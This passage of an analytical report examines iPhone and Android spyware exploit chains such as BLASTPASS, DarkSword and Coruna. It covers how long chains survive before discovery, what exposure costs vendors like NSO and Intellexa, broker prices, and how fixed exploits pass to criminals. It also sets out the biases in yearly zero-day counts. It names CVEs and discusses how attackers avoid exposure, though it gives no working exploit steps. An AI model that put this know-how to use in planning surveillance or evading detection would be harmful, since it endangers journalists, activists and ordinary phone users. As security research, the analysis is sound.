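Some of these minimums, including the one for BLASTPASS, are a poor guide to how long the exploit was in use. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) reports that researchers found the exploit while checking one person's phone, and Apple fixed it about a week later. NSO might have been using it for days or for a year before then.

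It is unclear when Apple learned of the flaw Graphite used. Apple must have known enough to fix it by February 10, but it hasn't said who reported it or when. The one phone confirmed to be infected ran iOS 18.2.1 into early February, although Apple had released 18.3 in late January, so SecurityWeek's statement that the targeted phones were fully up to date when the attackers got in is slightly too strong. Installing 18.3 would not have helped, though, because it didn't contain the fix either.

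The starting date for the WhatsApp and Apple flaws is approximate. It comes from Amnesty International's account of WhatsApp's warnings, which covered attacks over the previous 90 days.

DarkSword is an exploit chain that infects iPhones through web pages, so it isn't a zero-click attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) dates the first attacks Google saw to early November 2025. A component that the attackers added that month didn't account for iOS 18.7, which Apple had released two months earlier, so Google's analysts suspect that someone wrote the component months before these attackers obtained or used it.

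Operation Triangulation has by far the longest record. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered it in 2023 after noticing suspicious traffic from iPhones on its own office network, and the oldest traces it found dated from 2019. Those traces show the age of the campaign, but the attackers may have changed exploits during it. The chain Kaspersky captured worked on versions up to iOS 16.2, which Apple released in December 2022, so someone had at least kept it up to date. An operator who can keep replacing parts of a chain may read people's phones for years even if no single exploit lasts that long.

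### Why caught chains give too low an estimate

All six of these chains were caught, so their average lifespan is not a sound estimate of how long a chain typically lasts. The list necessarily omits chains that are still working, including any that have been working for a very long time.

Suppose attackers start using ten chains on the same day. Investigators catch three, after three, five and ten months. The other seven still work after two years. Someone who looks only at the caught chains will calculate an average life of six months, but the ten chains together have already lasted 18.6 months on average, and that average is still rising.

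Some chains also stop working without anyone catching them. KISMET, the iMessage exploit that preceded FORCEDENTRY, may be one. Marczak and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody has publicly identified the flaw behind it. They suspect that BlastDoor, the sandbox Apple introduced in iOS 14, made KISMET unusable through iMessage even if the flaw itself remained. An exploit ended by a routine update may have been short-lived, so not every missing chain would raise the average lifespan. But given the chains still in use and the late first-use dates, the public record probably understates how long chains last.

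### RAND's estimate of seven years

The best way around this bias is to get an attacker's own records, which include the exploits nobody has caught. Ablon and Bogart did this for RAND in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). An exploit-development group, given the pseudonym BUSBY, gave them information on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products.

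Ablon and Bogart looked for two dates for each exploit. The "birth" was the day BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting. The "death" was the day someone else made the flaw public, even in a mailing-list post whose writer didn't realize it was a security problem. Three analysts searched vulnerability databases and other public sources, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw. More than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown when the data ended in March 2016, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, a statistical method common in medicine that counts those exploits as having lasted at least until that date. They had the dates they needed for 127 exploits.

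The average life expectancy was 6.9 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The study also says that any given exploit is likely to last between 5.4 and 8.8 years, but given that spread, this range makes sense as the uncertainty in the average, not as the likely life of a single exploit. None of the characteristics tested, such as the type of flaw or the platform, clearly predicted how long an exploit lasted, though the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

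Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often outsiders found the same flaws. In the median year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile. The figure was below 1 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over the whole 14 years. These numbers are not precise forecasts, and the yearly rate varied a lot. If an attacker lost a steady 5.7 percent a year, the average exploit would last about 17 years instead of 6.9.

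Logan Brown of Exodus, a company that sells exploits, disputed the result at once. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, he put the average shelf life closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years, and said that fixes and disclosures had become much more common over roughly the previous five years. This is one seller's impression, but it covers a more recent period than most of RAND's data.

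Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's sample was small and may have been unusual. It adds that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government stockpiles worry more about a rival agency finding the same flaw in secret. That gap is serious for the debate about stockpiles but matters less for how long an exploit lasts, because a rival that wants to use the flaw has no reason to report it.

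### Why phone chains under heavy use are different

RAND measures an exploit's life from when BUSBY finds the flaw, before the group has written an exploit and possibly long before anyone uses it. An exploit that went unused for six years would count as long-lived. Ablon and Bogart also left out 20 to 30 exploits because they were operationally sensitive. Those may well have included the ones in active use, which would be the most relevant to the record of phone attacks.

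The data also covered software from 64 vendors, while a modern phone attack usually needs several flaws in the same device. Ablon and Bogart note that losing one component can stop an exploit from working. If a chain needed six flaws, and each lasted 6.9 years on average with a constant risk of discovery, the first loss would come after about 14 months on average. This assumes that the flaws are independent and the attacker has no spares. So even RAND's long lifetimes don't imply that a whole phone chain would last seven years.

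Buying exploits also seems to shorten their lives. Those that BUSBY had bought lasted only 1.4 years on average, which is a disadvantage for spyware companies, since they buy some of theirs.

Using newer data, up to August 2022, Tierney and colleagues estimate a median life of 91 days and an average of 132 for 20 phone flaws, most or all of which attackers had exploited. The longest was 491 days. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 6.9 years, because Tierney and colleagues usually didn't know when a flaw had first appeared and so counted from the last major software update before its discovery. By that method, a flaw on an iPhone will rarely seem much older than a year, since Apple releases a major version every fall. FORCEDENTRY would get a life of just under a year, counted from the release of iOS 14, although it relied on a feature from 2007. The estimate also draws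 on flaws that someone had already discovered, so it is again biased toward caught exploits.

Their figures on updates are more useful. Phone makers released minor updates every 20 days on average, the fastest pace of the nine types of product in the study. An update can break an exploit without fixing the flaw behind it, for example by moving something in memory, so attackers have to keep testing and adjusting their chains. In a model of the Marine Corps' needs, Tierney and colleagues assumed the Corps would develop 100 attack tools over five years. That was too few to keep five working at all times if each tool lasted only until about the next minor update.

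*Incorporating Perishability and Obsolescence into Cyberweapon Scheduling* (Lidestri, 2022) separates two risks that help reconcile these numbers. *Obsolescence* is the risk that the maker fixes a flaw before the attacker uses it. *Perishability* is the short life of a weapon once someone starts using it. RAND's study is mostly evidence about obsolescence, while the six dated cases show what can happen after use begins.

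### The risk from each new target

An exploit chain is less likely to survive the more targets it is used against. If each attack on a new target independently has the same chance *p* of leading someone to find the exploit and get it fixed, the chain survives *n* targets with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance of exposure per target | Survives 10 targets | Survives 100 targets | Survives 1,000 targets |
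|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |

If each target carries a 1 percent risk of exposing the chain, an attacker who targets ten people will probably keep it. One who targets 100 will more likely than not lose it, and one who targets 1,000 has about one chance in 23,000 of keeping it. The average chain would reach 100 targets, including the one that exposes it.

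Nobody knows *p*, and it surely differs between operators, depending on how carefully they work, whom they target and how closely the phone maker is watching. IT Business reports that Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab thought the BLASTPASS attackers had probably made a mistake during the installation, which is how the researchers found them. If each attempt carries its own risk, *n* should be the number of attempts, including failed ones and repeat infections of the same person, such as those of the Italian activist Luca Casarini on seven dates. That number can be much larger than the number of people.

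Spyware companies' customers can use up a chain very quickly. In 2019 NSO's WhatsApp exploit hit more than 1,400 phones in the two weeks observed, according to Marczak and colleagues. Intellexa's base price in 2021 covered up to 100 infections per customer, so ten such customers could reach 1,000 infections with one chain.

If *p* is again 1 percent, a chain used on 1,000 targets a year would last about five weeks on average before a target exposed it. If an agency used it on ten people a year, exposure by a target would take about ten years on average, and the chain would probably fail for other reasons first. If an unused chain lasts one year on average, as Brown's estimate suggests, it has a 37 percent chance of surviving its first year. Using it on ten people lowers that to 33 percent. For an attacker this selective, routine software changes and other people's discoveries are a much greater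 threat than exposure by a target.

### When one exposure leads to another

Traces from one phone help investigators recognize the spyware on the next, so the targets aren't independent. For example, the implant that FORCEDENTRY installed used the process name "setframed", which Citizen Lab had seen in a July 2020 attack on an Al Jazeera journalist but hadn't published.

Servers and accounts create similar links, such as the iMessage account shared by the two Graphite cases. Apple may be able to search for such an account across all its users. Targets may also know each other. When one journalist in a newsroom gets a warning, colleagues often have their phones checked too.

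The risk of exposure per target can rise as the attacker goes on, for example if investigators learn to recognize the attacker's server. Suppose the risk is 1 percent for each of the first 50 targets and 5 percent for each of the next 50. The chance that the chain survives all 100 is then about 5 percent, compared with 37 percent if the risk had stayed at 1 percent.

Links between targets can also make the simple formula too pessimistic. Suppose two companies each use a chain on 100 people. The careful one has a risk of 0.1 percent per target, and the careless one a risk of 1.9 percent. At the average risk of 1 percent, the formula gives a chain a 37 percent chance of survival. But the careful company's chain has a 90 percent chance and the careless one's has 15 percent, so the average is about 53 percent. Estimates of *p* based on attackers who got caught will therefore be of little use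 for predicting how long a careful attacker's chain lasts.

Giving each customer separate servers and accounts limits these links. But customers normally share the exploit itself, so a careful police force can lose its access because a careless one in another country sent the same file to the wrong person. An agency that uses its own chain avoids this risk.

### Why a fix does not end an exploit's use

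After a fix is released, the chain still works on phones that don't have it. This probably explains why Stelios Kouloglou's phone was infected a second time, and may explain the Serbian student's infection if Citizen Lab's version number is correct.

DarkSword shows how hard it can be to give a chain a date of death. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists six flaws, which Apple fixed at different times:

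| What the flaw was for | Flaw | iOS versions with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Running code in Safari on phones older than iOS 18.6 | CVE-2025-31277 | 18.6 |
| Running code in Safari on iOS 18.6 and 18.7 | CVE-2025-43529 | 18.7.3 and 26.2 |
| Getting past the signed code addresses | CVE-2026-20700 | 26.3 |
| Leaving the web page's sandbox | CVE-2025-14174 | 18.7.3 and 26.2 |
| Leaving the graphics process's sandbox | CVE-2025-43510 | 18.7.2 and 26.1 |
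| Taking over the kernel | CVE-2025-43520 | 18.7.2 and 26.1 |

After Apple fixed the first Safari flaw, the developers used a different one to get into updated phones and kept the rest of the chain. To support iOS 18.7, they added that version's memory positions to the same exploit. The chain therefore has several short lifetimes if each version counts as a new chain, or one longer lifetime if measured by the parts the versions share.

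The last fix came in February 2026, but a phone that installed iOS 18.7.2 in November 2025 was already protected against the version Google describes, because the chain needed every step and the last two no longer worked. Yet a suspected Russian espionage group was still using DarkSword on Ukrainian websites in March 2026. That group's copy supported only iOS 18.4 to 18.6, so it could infect only phones that had gone about six months without a major update.

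Ablon and Bogart described this kind of repair in 2017. They wrote that a dead exploit can return if its developer finds a replacement for the lost component, which may be easy or difficult. They also described "zombie" flaws, which the maker has removed from the latest version, often without noticing them, but which can still be exploited in older versions, so they recommended that attackers keep looking through old code.

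Shared parts can also hurt attackers. When someone else's exploit is exposed, exploit developers have to check whether their own use any of the same parts. One discovery can therefore end several chains, including some that no investigator has ever seen.

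## What exposure costs the spyware companies, and where burned exploits go

A spyware company that loses an exploit chain has to buy or build another. The size of the loss depends on prices that buyers and sellers mostly keep secret, though advertisements and court cases reveal some of them. The company or its suppliers may recover part of the loss by selling the old chain, which can then end up with criminals.

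### What brokers offer and what sellers get

Some brokers publish what they will pay for phone exploits, and the top offers have risen steeply since Zerodium's $1 million iPhone deal in 2015. Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a chain of iPhone exploits in its 2024 price list. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, advertised up to $20 million in September 2023 for a full chain against iPhones or Android phones. Advance Security Solutions, a newer broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered the same amount in August 2025 for a tool that could take over any smartphone through a text message.

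An advertised price is what a buyer says it would pay for the ideal product, and sellers may never have received that much. A broker can publish a huge figure for free, and doing so attracts sellers and press coverage. The rise in advertised prices since 2015 could mean that phones have become harder to hack, but it could also mean that more governments are buying.

Contracts are better evidence, and a criminal case in Washington made some of them public. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, a division of the defense contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the US government and its allies. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams stole eight "cyber-exploit components" over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The court sentenced him in February 2026, and on the same day the US Treasury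 named the broker as Operation Zero and sanctioned it.

Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives the terms of several deals. Williams signed the first in 2022, for about $240,000, and sold another tool in June 2025 for $500,000. A contract from December 2023 promised him $2 million, which matched a bounty the broker had advertised that September. The broker therefore agreed to pay at least one of its advertised prices, although that price was only a tenth of its headline offer.

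The contracts generally promised one payment once the broker had confirmed that the code worked, and more later if it kept working. The June 2025 contract split the price into $300,000 up front and two later payments of $100,000. If those later payments carried the usual condition, and a fix had been released the day after the first payment, the broker would not have owed Williams the remaining $200,000. Exposure therefore hurts exploit suppliers as well as the companies that use the exploits. One contract also paid Williams $10,000 a month for at least three months to keep an exploit working.

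All the contracts together promised Williams more than $4 million, and court documents confirm upfront payments of more than $1.3 million. The government put his employer's loss at $35 million, but that figure is shaky. Zero Day writes that its source is unclear, and Williams's lawyer complained of having too little time to challenge the company's claims. If the figure is even roughly right, Operation Zero got the tools for a fraction of their value to Trenchant. Williams could sell them cheaply because he had not paid to develop them. A buyer who needs to replace a burned exploit and is willing to buy a stolen one may pay much less than the price lists suggest.

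### NSO after WhatsApp

NSO's attack on about 1,400 WhatsApp users in 2019 led to a lawsuit that forced the company to reveal how it replaced delivery methods that stopped working. Court filings describe three successive ways of delivering Pegasus through WhatsApp. The first, which NSO called Heaven, used a program that imitated the real WhatsApp app and directed phones to a server NSO chose. WhatsApp stopped it by changing its own servers in September and December 2018.

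By February 2019 NSO had a replacement named Eden, which went through WhatsApp's relay servers. NSO used Eden in the attack on the 1,400 users. WhatsApp blocked it in May 2019 and sued in October. NSO then turned to a third method, Erised, and kept offering it to customers for more than six months after WhatsApp sued. WhatsApp's changes blocked Erised sometime after May 2020.

NSO needed only about two months to replace Heaven with Eden, and being sued did not stop it from attacking the same app again. But the work was expensive. According to trial testimony, NSO's research and development department spent $52 million in 2023 and $59 million in 2024, and the company lost money in both years. Not all of that spending went to replacing burned exploits, since NSO would have needed researchers anyway.

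The court's penalties were small by comparison. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October the judge, Phyllis Hamilton, cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. At its 2024 rate of spending, NSO would spend $4 million on research in less than a month, and the jury's original $167 million in almost three years.

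Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO had argued that an injunction could put it out of business, so the ban may matter more than the money. But the order protects only WhatsApp. In December 2025, two months after the ruling, Pegasus infected the Serbian student activist's iPhone through iMessage.

NSO's sale price suggests that the company has still suffered. A 2019 buyout valued it at about $1 billion. In the fall of 2025, NSO said that an American group had invested tens of millions of dollars and taken control. Exposure probably contributed to this decline, because public reporting led to the US trade restrictions and WhatsApp's discovery led to the lawsuit. But NSO also carried heavy debts from the buyout, so its decline doesn't cleanly measure the effect of exposure. NSO still sells Pegasus and is trying to get off the US trade blacklist.

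### Intellexa under sanctions

Intellexa has faced similar pressure with less visible damage. The US Commerce Department restricted trade with it in July 2023, and in March and September 2024 the Treasury sanctioned its founder, Tal Dilian, and other people and companies connected with it. Google's threat analysts reported in December 2025 that the company was still thriving. They attributed to it 15 of the about 70 zero-days they had documented since 2021.

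Phone and browser makers have fixed all 15 flaws, so Intellexa lost one about every four months on average, but it still had working exploits to sell. This fits the view that exposure is a business cost.

Google can see Intellexa's exploits but not its finances. NSO kept attacking phones while it was losing money, and outsiders learned of the losses only because of a lawsuit. Intellexa might be paying heavily for replacement exploits too. The Treasury lifted some of the sanctions in December 2025, which also makes their effect harder to judge.

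### Coruna passes through three sets of hands

Coruna, a kit for attacking iPhones through web pages, is the best-documented example of what happens to exploits after the flaws they use are fixed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) counts 23 exploits that form five full chains. Together they target iPhones running iOS 13.0 (released in September 2019) through iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). When someone opens a page that carries the kit, it checks the phone's model and software version and loads the exploits that fit.

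The exploits that first run code in Safari give an idea of how often the developers needed a new one:

| Code name | iOS versions attacked | Version with the fix | Release of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| buffout | 13 to 15.1.1 | 15.2 | December 2021 |
| jacurutu | 15.2 to 15.5 | 15.6 | July 2022 |
| bluebird | 15.6 to 16.1.2 | 16.2 | December 2022 |
| terrorbird | 16.2 to 16.5.1 | 16.6 | July 2023 |
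| cassowary | 16.6 to 17.2.1 | 17.3 and 16.7.5 | January 2024 |

About every six months, Apple fixed the flaw the kit used to get in, and after each of the first four fixes the developers had another exploit for the versions that followed. They may have written some of these exploits after Apple had already fixed the flaws involved, to cover older phones, so the table doesn't prove that they always had a zero-day ready. But it does show that they could keep the product going through four such fixes. The kit has no Safari exploit for phones with the fifth fix. Kaspersky's *Coruna*, which traces one of the kit's kernel exploits to Operation Triangulation, found that all five kernel exploits grew out of the same code. Much of the developers' investment was in that shared code, which they could still use after Apple fixed a particular flaw.

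Google first saw parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed spyware company used them in a highly targeted attack. Google recovered the exploit cassowary, which used a flaw Apple had fixed 13 months earlier. So a government paying for spyware was using an exploit that worked only on phones more than a year behind on updates.

In the summer of 2025 the same kit, Coruna, turned up on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of local services and sellers of industrial equipment. A suspected Russian espionage group had put it there and served it only to selected iPhone users from one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using Coruna on a very large number of fake finance websites, including a copy of a cryptocurrency exchange. These sites urged visitors to return on an iPhone and attacked iPhone users regardless of location.

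The criminals wanted money, not surveillance. Their implant searched photos for QR codes and notes for phrases such as "bank account", and it had modules to steal from 18 apps, mostly cryptocurrency wallets. On one site they carelessly published a debugging version of the kit with the developers' code names left in, which is how Google learned it was called Coruna.

CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* cites iVerify's estimate that the attack affected at least 42,000 devices. Smalley restates this as cryptocurrency thefts from more than 42,000 devices, a stronger claim because some infected phones may not have had a wallet.

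Google Threat Intelligence Group says it is unclear how Coruna passed from one user to the next, but that the pattern suggests an active market in second-hand exploits. The owner of a secret exploit has a good reason not to share it, because every new user might expose it, but that reason is much weaker once the flaw is fixed.

### Who built Coruna

iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) says a state almost certainly built the kit and that the state was "very likely the United States". In another post, iVerify was more careful and wrote only of similarities to earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government. That post also says that Google had described a spyware company as the developer. In fact, Google wrote that a spyware company's customer had used the kit, and it did not say who made it.

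iVerify's Rocky Cole told CyberScoop that the code was superb and that its comments contained the kind of insider jokes he knew from the American defense industry. Google agrees that native English speakers wrote the comments. This is suggestive, but not much more than that. Trenchant, for example, grew out of two Australian firms, so native English in an exploit doesn't point to one country even when the final customer is the US government. The link to Triangulation, which Russia blames on the United States, doesn't settle the question either. The National Security Agency declined to comment on Russia's accusation.

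Some people connect the Coruna kit with Peter Williams. Smalley reports as fact that it was stolen from a defense contractor and has been "directly tied" to what Williams did. The public court record doesn't support that much certainty, because the Department of Justice does not name any of the eight components or say which devices they attacked.

The theory is still plausible. Coruna first appeared while Williams was selling, between April 2022 and June 2025, and Operation Zero's clients include the Russian government. The Treasury says Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorized user. According to Zero Day, Williams himself noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold. But the connection is speculative for now. Coruna has 23 exploits, Williams sold eight components, and nobody has publicly shown that any of the eight are in the kit.

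The Williams case shows that an exploit can spread without being burned first. Trenchant kept its code on a network not connected to the internet, and Williams carried it out on a portable hard drive. When the company learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, it put Williams in charge of the inquiry. He sold another tool in June 2025, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft.

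### DarkSword reaches several users at once

DarkSword spread faster than Coruna, and while some of its flaws were still zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the first attacks in early November 2025, on a website that imitated Snapchat and targeted people in Saudi Arabia. Later that month the chain appeared in Turkey, in an attack linked to the Turkish spyware company PARS Defense. By December, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was attacking Ukrainians with DarkSword. In January 2026, another PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia.

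Attackers exploited three of the six flaws before Apple had fixed them. All these users had essentially the same exploits, and Google thinks each adapted the same code from DarkSword's developers, whom it doesn't identify. Most of the users added their own implants.

The groups differed a lot in how carefully they worked. PARS Defense encrypted the exploits on their way to the phone and disguised parts of the code. The attackers in Saudi Arabia were sloppier, and one of their updates sent the exploit for iOS 18.7 to every phone, whatever version it was running. A comment in the Russian group's code suggests the group didn't know whether one of the steps was necessary.

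PARS Defense's precautions could not protect the exploit chain from the other users' mistakes. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, within about two months of the first attack it saw. Selling to several users at once earned the developers more money before the fix, but probably also led to an earlier fix.

### The kits in wide circulation

By the fall of 2026 Coruna and DarkSword were available to almost anyone. *DarkSword/Coruna Open Directory Finding Report* (Lake, 2026) describes files from both kits in a folder on the open internet. Criminals no longer needed to find a flaw or even buy an exploit, so they put their effort into delivering the exploits.

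One group bought expired web addresses that had once belonged to advertising and analytics services. *DeadTag* (Helme, 2026) explains that thousands of websites still load code from such addresses, so whoever owns one can send an exploit to the visitors of every site that loads code from it. Another group buys ads. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) tied more than 480 web domains to this group between May and November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries. A person has to tap the ad, so this is a one-click attack. The group's software records which sales channel brought in each stolen wallet.

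Capable states use second-hand exploits too. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) reports that APT29, a hacking group linked to the Russian state, put DarkSword on websites likely to interest people involved in the war in Ukraine. The hacked sites included one related to the Bulgarian military and one belonging to an American chemical industry trade association. For phones on an older version of iOS, the attackers combined one of DarkSword's Safari flaws with a different flaw to steal browser cookies. A state with its own researchers might still use a second-hand chain because it is cheap and its discovery would not expose anything the state wanted to keep secret.

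iVerify's figures suggest how far the balance has shifted. Smalley reports that about 75 percent of the infections it detected came from criminals with Coruna or DarkSword, and the other 25 percent from products such as Pegasus. In December 2024, before either kit was in circulation, iVerify had found Pegasus on 2.5 of every 1,000 phones it scanned. The rate for all spyware on consumer phones is now about 1.1 per 1,000. This doesn't mean that Pegasus has become rarer, because many of the earlier users had a reason to suspect spyware, while the newer ones are mostly ordinary consumers. For the same reason, the 75 percent describes iVerify's users, and the share would be different among, say, journalists who have received a warning from Apple.

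### Who is worse off after a fix

There is some evidence that exposure forces attackers into costly replacements, and some that it leaves dangerous tools for others to pick up. NSO and the makers of Coruna had to replace exploits repeatedly, and DarkSword's developers lost three zero-days within months. But the fixes that made these exploits less valuable to their first owners also gave somebody a reason to sell them on.

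Investigators are not mainly to blame for the spread. Coruna had already passed through three sets of users before Google published anything about it in March 2026, and Apple had fixed the newest Safari flaw that Coruna used two years before that. Publication may have helped the kits spread further, since criminals then knew what to look for. But if Apple had never fixed the flaws, the original owners could have kept using them against fully updated phones, and a thief like Williams could still have sold them.

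The harm and the benefit mostly fall on different people. A minister or activist who installs every update is safer after a fix, because an attacker then needs a new and expensive exploit. Someone with an old version of iOS may be in more danger, because an exploit chain that a government once reserved for a few targets is now available to people who will use it on anyone. iVerify found fewer infections on company phones than on consumers' phones, 0.7 per 1,000 scans, and attributes the difference partly to companies forcing employees to update.

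This division would no longer hold if the criminals could turn old kits into attacks on updated phones. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned in March that several groups now have advanced techniques from Coruna and can combine them with newly discovered flaws. Roshan and Stein found a possible sign of this in leaked code from the ad group. One branch, GhostWave, is meant for iPhones that already have the fixes against DarkSword. It refers to an exploit for iOS 26.3, the version in which Apple fixed the last of DarkSword's flaws. The exploit file was missing, so nobody outside the group can tell whether it exists or works.

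The obvious remedy for exploits that are known to work is to get the fixes onto more phones. WhatsApp began pushing iPhone users to update at the end of November 2026. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) reports that the company will require everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS to update over the following weeks, even if it has seen no sign of an attack on their phone. WhatsApp did not name the exploits behind its decision, but they are probably Coruna and DarkSword.

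## What counts of exploited phone flaws can and cannot show

If fixes are wearing attackers down, we might expect to see it in statistics on exploited flaws. The longest-running public figures come from Google, which counts the zero-days that attackers are known to have exploited each year. Its latest review, by Charrier and colleagues, covers all kinds of software, from Windows to office firewalls, and flaws in mobile operating systems are a small part of the total.

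| Year | Total when first published | Total in the latest review | In mobile operating systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 97 | 100 | 17 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 | 9 |
| 2025 | 90 | 90 | 15 |

Google counts a flaw if someone maliciously exploited it before a fix was publicly available. The 2025 figure covers flaws that became public that year, with a cutoff of December 31. Much of the count comes from other people's discoveries, and Google can't confirm all of them. Stone and Sadowski (2024) write in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* that Google's own teams found only 29 of the 97 flaws counted for 2023.

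The totals change as people uncover older attacks. By the time SecurityWeek published *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*, the 2023 total had already risen from 97 to 98. The 2025 total of 90 will probably rise a little too.

### One operation can count as one, three or five

Google counts flaws, not attacks. Suppose a spy agency breaks into a minister's phone with a chain of five flaws. If investigators recover only the file that started the attack, the operation adds one to the count. If they recover the whole chain, it adds five, or three if the phone's maker had already fixed two of the flaws. A flaw used on one phone counts the same as a flaw used on 1,400.

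This matters when interpreting the rise from 9 mobile flaws in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Google's analysts give three likely reasons for the rise. Several of the chains discovered in 2025 contained three or more flaws. Researchers also recovered more complete chains, where previously they had sometimes found only a single flaw. Finally, attackers, particularly spyware companies, found new ways around recent defenses. Longer chains and more complete recoveries would raise the count even if the number of attacks had stayed the same. Two extra chains of three flaws each would account for the whole increase.

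The change is also small enough to be due to chance. If flaws turned up independently at an average rate of 12 a year, about one year in four would have 9 or fewer, and about one in four would have 15 or more. Flaws from the same chain tend to turn up together, which makes such swings more likely.

*We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) breaks down the 2023 figure of 17 mobile flaws into nine in Android and eight in iOS. All eight iOS flaws came from four exploit chains: BLASTPASS, Operation Triangulation, and two chains used by customers of the spyware companies Variston and Intellexa. Together the chains contained 12 flaws. The other four flaws were apparently in Safari, which Google counts under browsers.

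Attackers used 11 Safari flaws against iPhones that year, and seven Chrome flaws in chains against Android phones. Adding these to the official mobile figure of 17 gives 35 zero-days used against phones, about twice as many. At least seven of the Safari flaws don't belong to any of the four known chains. A browser flaw alone doesn't give an attacker control of an iPhone, so investigators probably saw only the first step of those attacks.

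The counts may also include some flaws twice. Stone and colleagues are highly confident that the WebP flaw used in BLASTPASS is the one Google fixed in Chrome, but the two have separate numbers in the public catalog of flaws.

### The year of disclosure is not the year of use

Google counts a flaw in the year it became public, which can be long after attackers began using it. One of the Triangulation flaws is in the 2023 count because Apple fixed it that July. But Apple's notice, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE 2023 38606*, mentions attacks only on versions of iOS older than 15.7.1, which came out in October 2022. Attackers were using the DarkSword exploit chain by November 2025, but one of its zero-days counts toward 2026 because Apple didn't fix it until that February.

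Yearly counts can even spread a single chain of flaws over several years. Charrier and colleagues describe an attack on Android phones that combined three flaws, with catalog numbers from 2023, 2024 and 2025. A table by year of disclosure probably counts one flaw from this chain in each of three different years.

### What never enters the count

A flaw enters the count only if someone catches an attack that uses it and the maker or someone else says so publicly. *Move, Patch, Get Out the Way* (Sadowski and Charrier, 2023) lists several possible reasons why the number of known zero-days tripled in 2021, including that Apple and Android began to include more information about exploitation in their security notes. Part of the increase may therefore be due to fuller disclosure rather than more attacks.

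Phone makers also fix flaws without knowing that anyone is exploiting them. In September 2026 Apple fixed 273 flaws across its products at once, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026), which links the number to the use of AI to find flaws. If a spy agency was secretly exploiting one of the 273, the update may have disabled its exploit without adding to the count of zero-days.

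Attacks on flaws that already have a fix don't count either, however many people they affect. Coruna infected an estimated 42,000 or more devices through flaws that Apple had fixed long before. A Russian campaign put exploits on Ukrainian and American websites in 2026, but it doesn't add to the count. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) reports that the security company Sekoia found the campaign used only flaws with existing fixes.

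It is not always clear whether an exploited flaw counts as a zero-day. In October 2022 the chip designer ARM fixed a flaw in its graphics software for Android phones. A month later Google caught attackers exploiting it, but the fix did not reach Android's security updates until April 2023. Google calls this a gray area and has sometimes counted such flaws as zero-days.

Investigators are more likely to catch some qualifying attacks than others. They examine the phones of people who ask for help, so they are more likely to find an exploit used on journalists who know a forensic lab than one used on officials whose ministry never checks. They can also see little of what happens inside an iPhone. Google's analysts think their count of exploited network equipment is too low because most of that equipment can't run monitoring software, and the same reasoning applies to phones.

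An exploit's chance of discovery also grows with the number of people it is used on. Suppose again that each target carries a 1 percent risk of exposing a flaw, and that attackers use ten flaws on ten people each and another ten on 300 people each. On average, investigators would catch about one of the flaws used on ten people and nine or ten of those used on 300. Someone counting only the caught flaws would conclude that nearly all zero-day attacks are broad campaigns, even though only half the flaws were used that way.

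These biases would matter less for trends if they stayed the same from year to year, but they don't. Charrier and colleagues believe attackers have become better at hiding, while more complete recoveries of chains push the count the other way. In its review of 2022, Google went through the reasons why the number might change and found good and bad ones for either direction:

| Change in the count | If things are getting better | If things are getting worse |
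|---|---|---|
| Rise | New barriers force attackers to use more flaws, investigators catch flaws sooner, or makers disclose more | Flaws are easier to find, or makers fix them only partly |
| Fall | Exploits take more time, money and skill | Investigators take longer to catch attacks, fixes reach users later, or attackers manage with simpler methods |

Google concluded that the number alone "can't tell us much about the state of security".

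### Who used the flaws

Google attributed 42 of the 90 zero-days in 2025 to a particular type of attacker, leaving 48 without a known user. The figures showing that spyware companies have overtaken state espionage groups are in a chart that news outlets have read in two ways.

SecurityWeek reports that spyware companies exploited 15 of the flaws and probably three more, while state espionage groups exploited 12 and probably three more. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* compares only the firm cases, 15 to 12, and at one point wrongly gives 42 as the number of zero-days Google tracked. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* includes the probable cases and gets 18 to 15. Adding the nine flaws that Google attributes to confirmed or likely criminals gives 42, Google's total for attributed flaws,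 so that total must include the probable cases.

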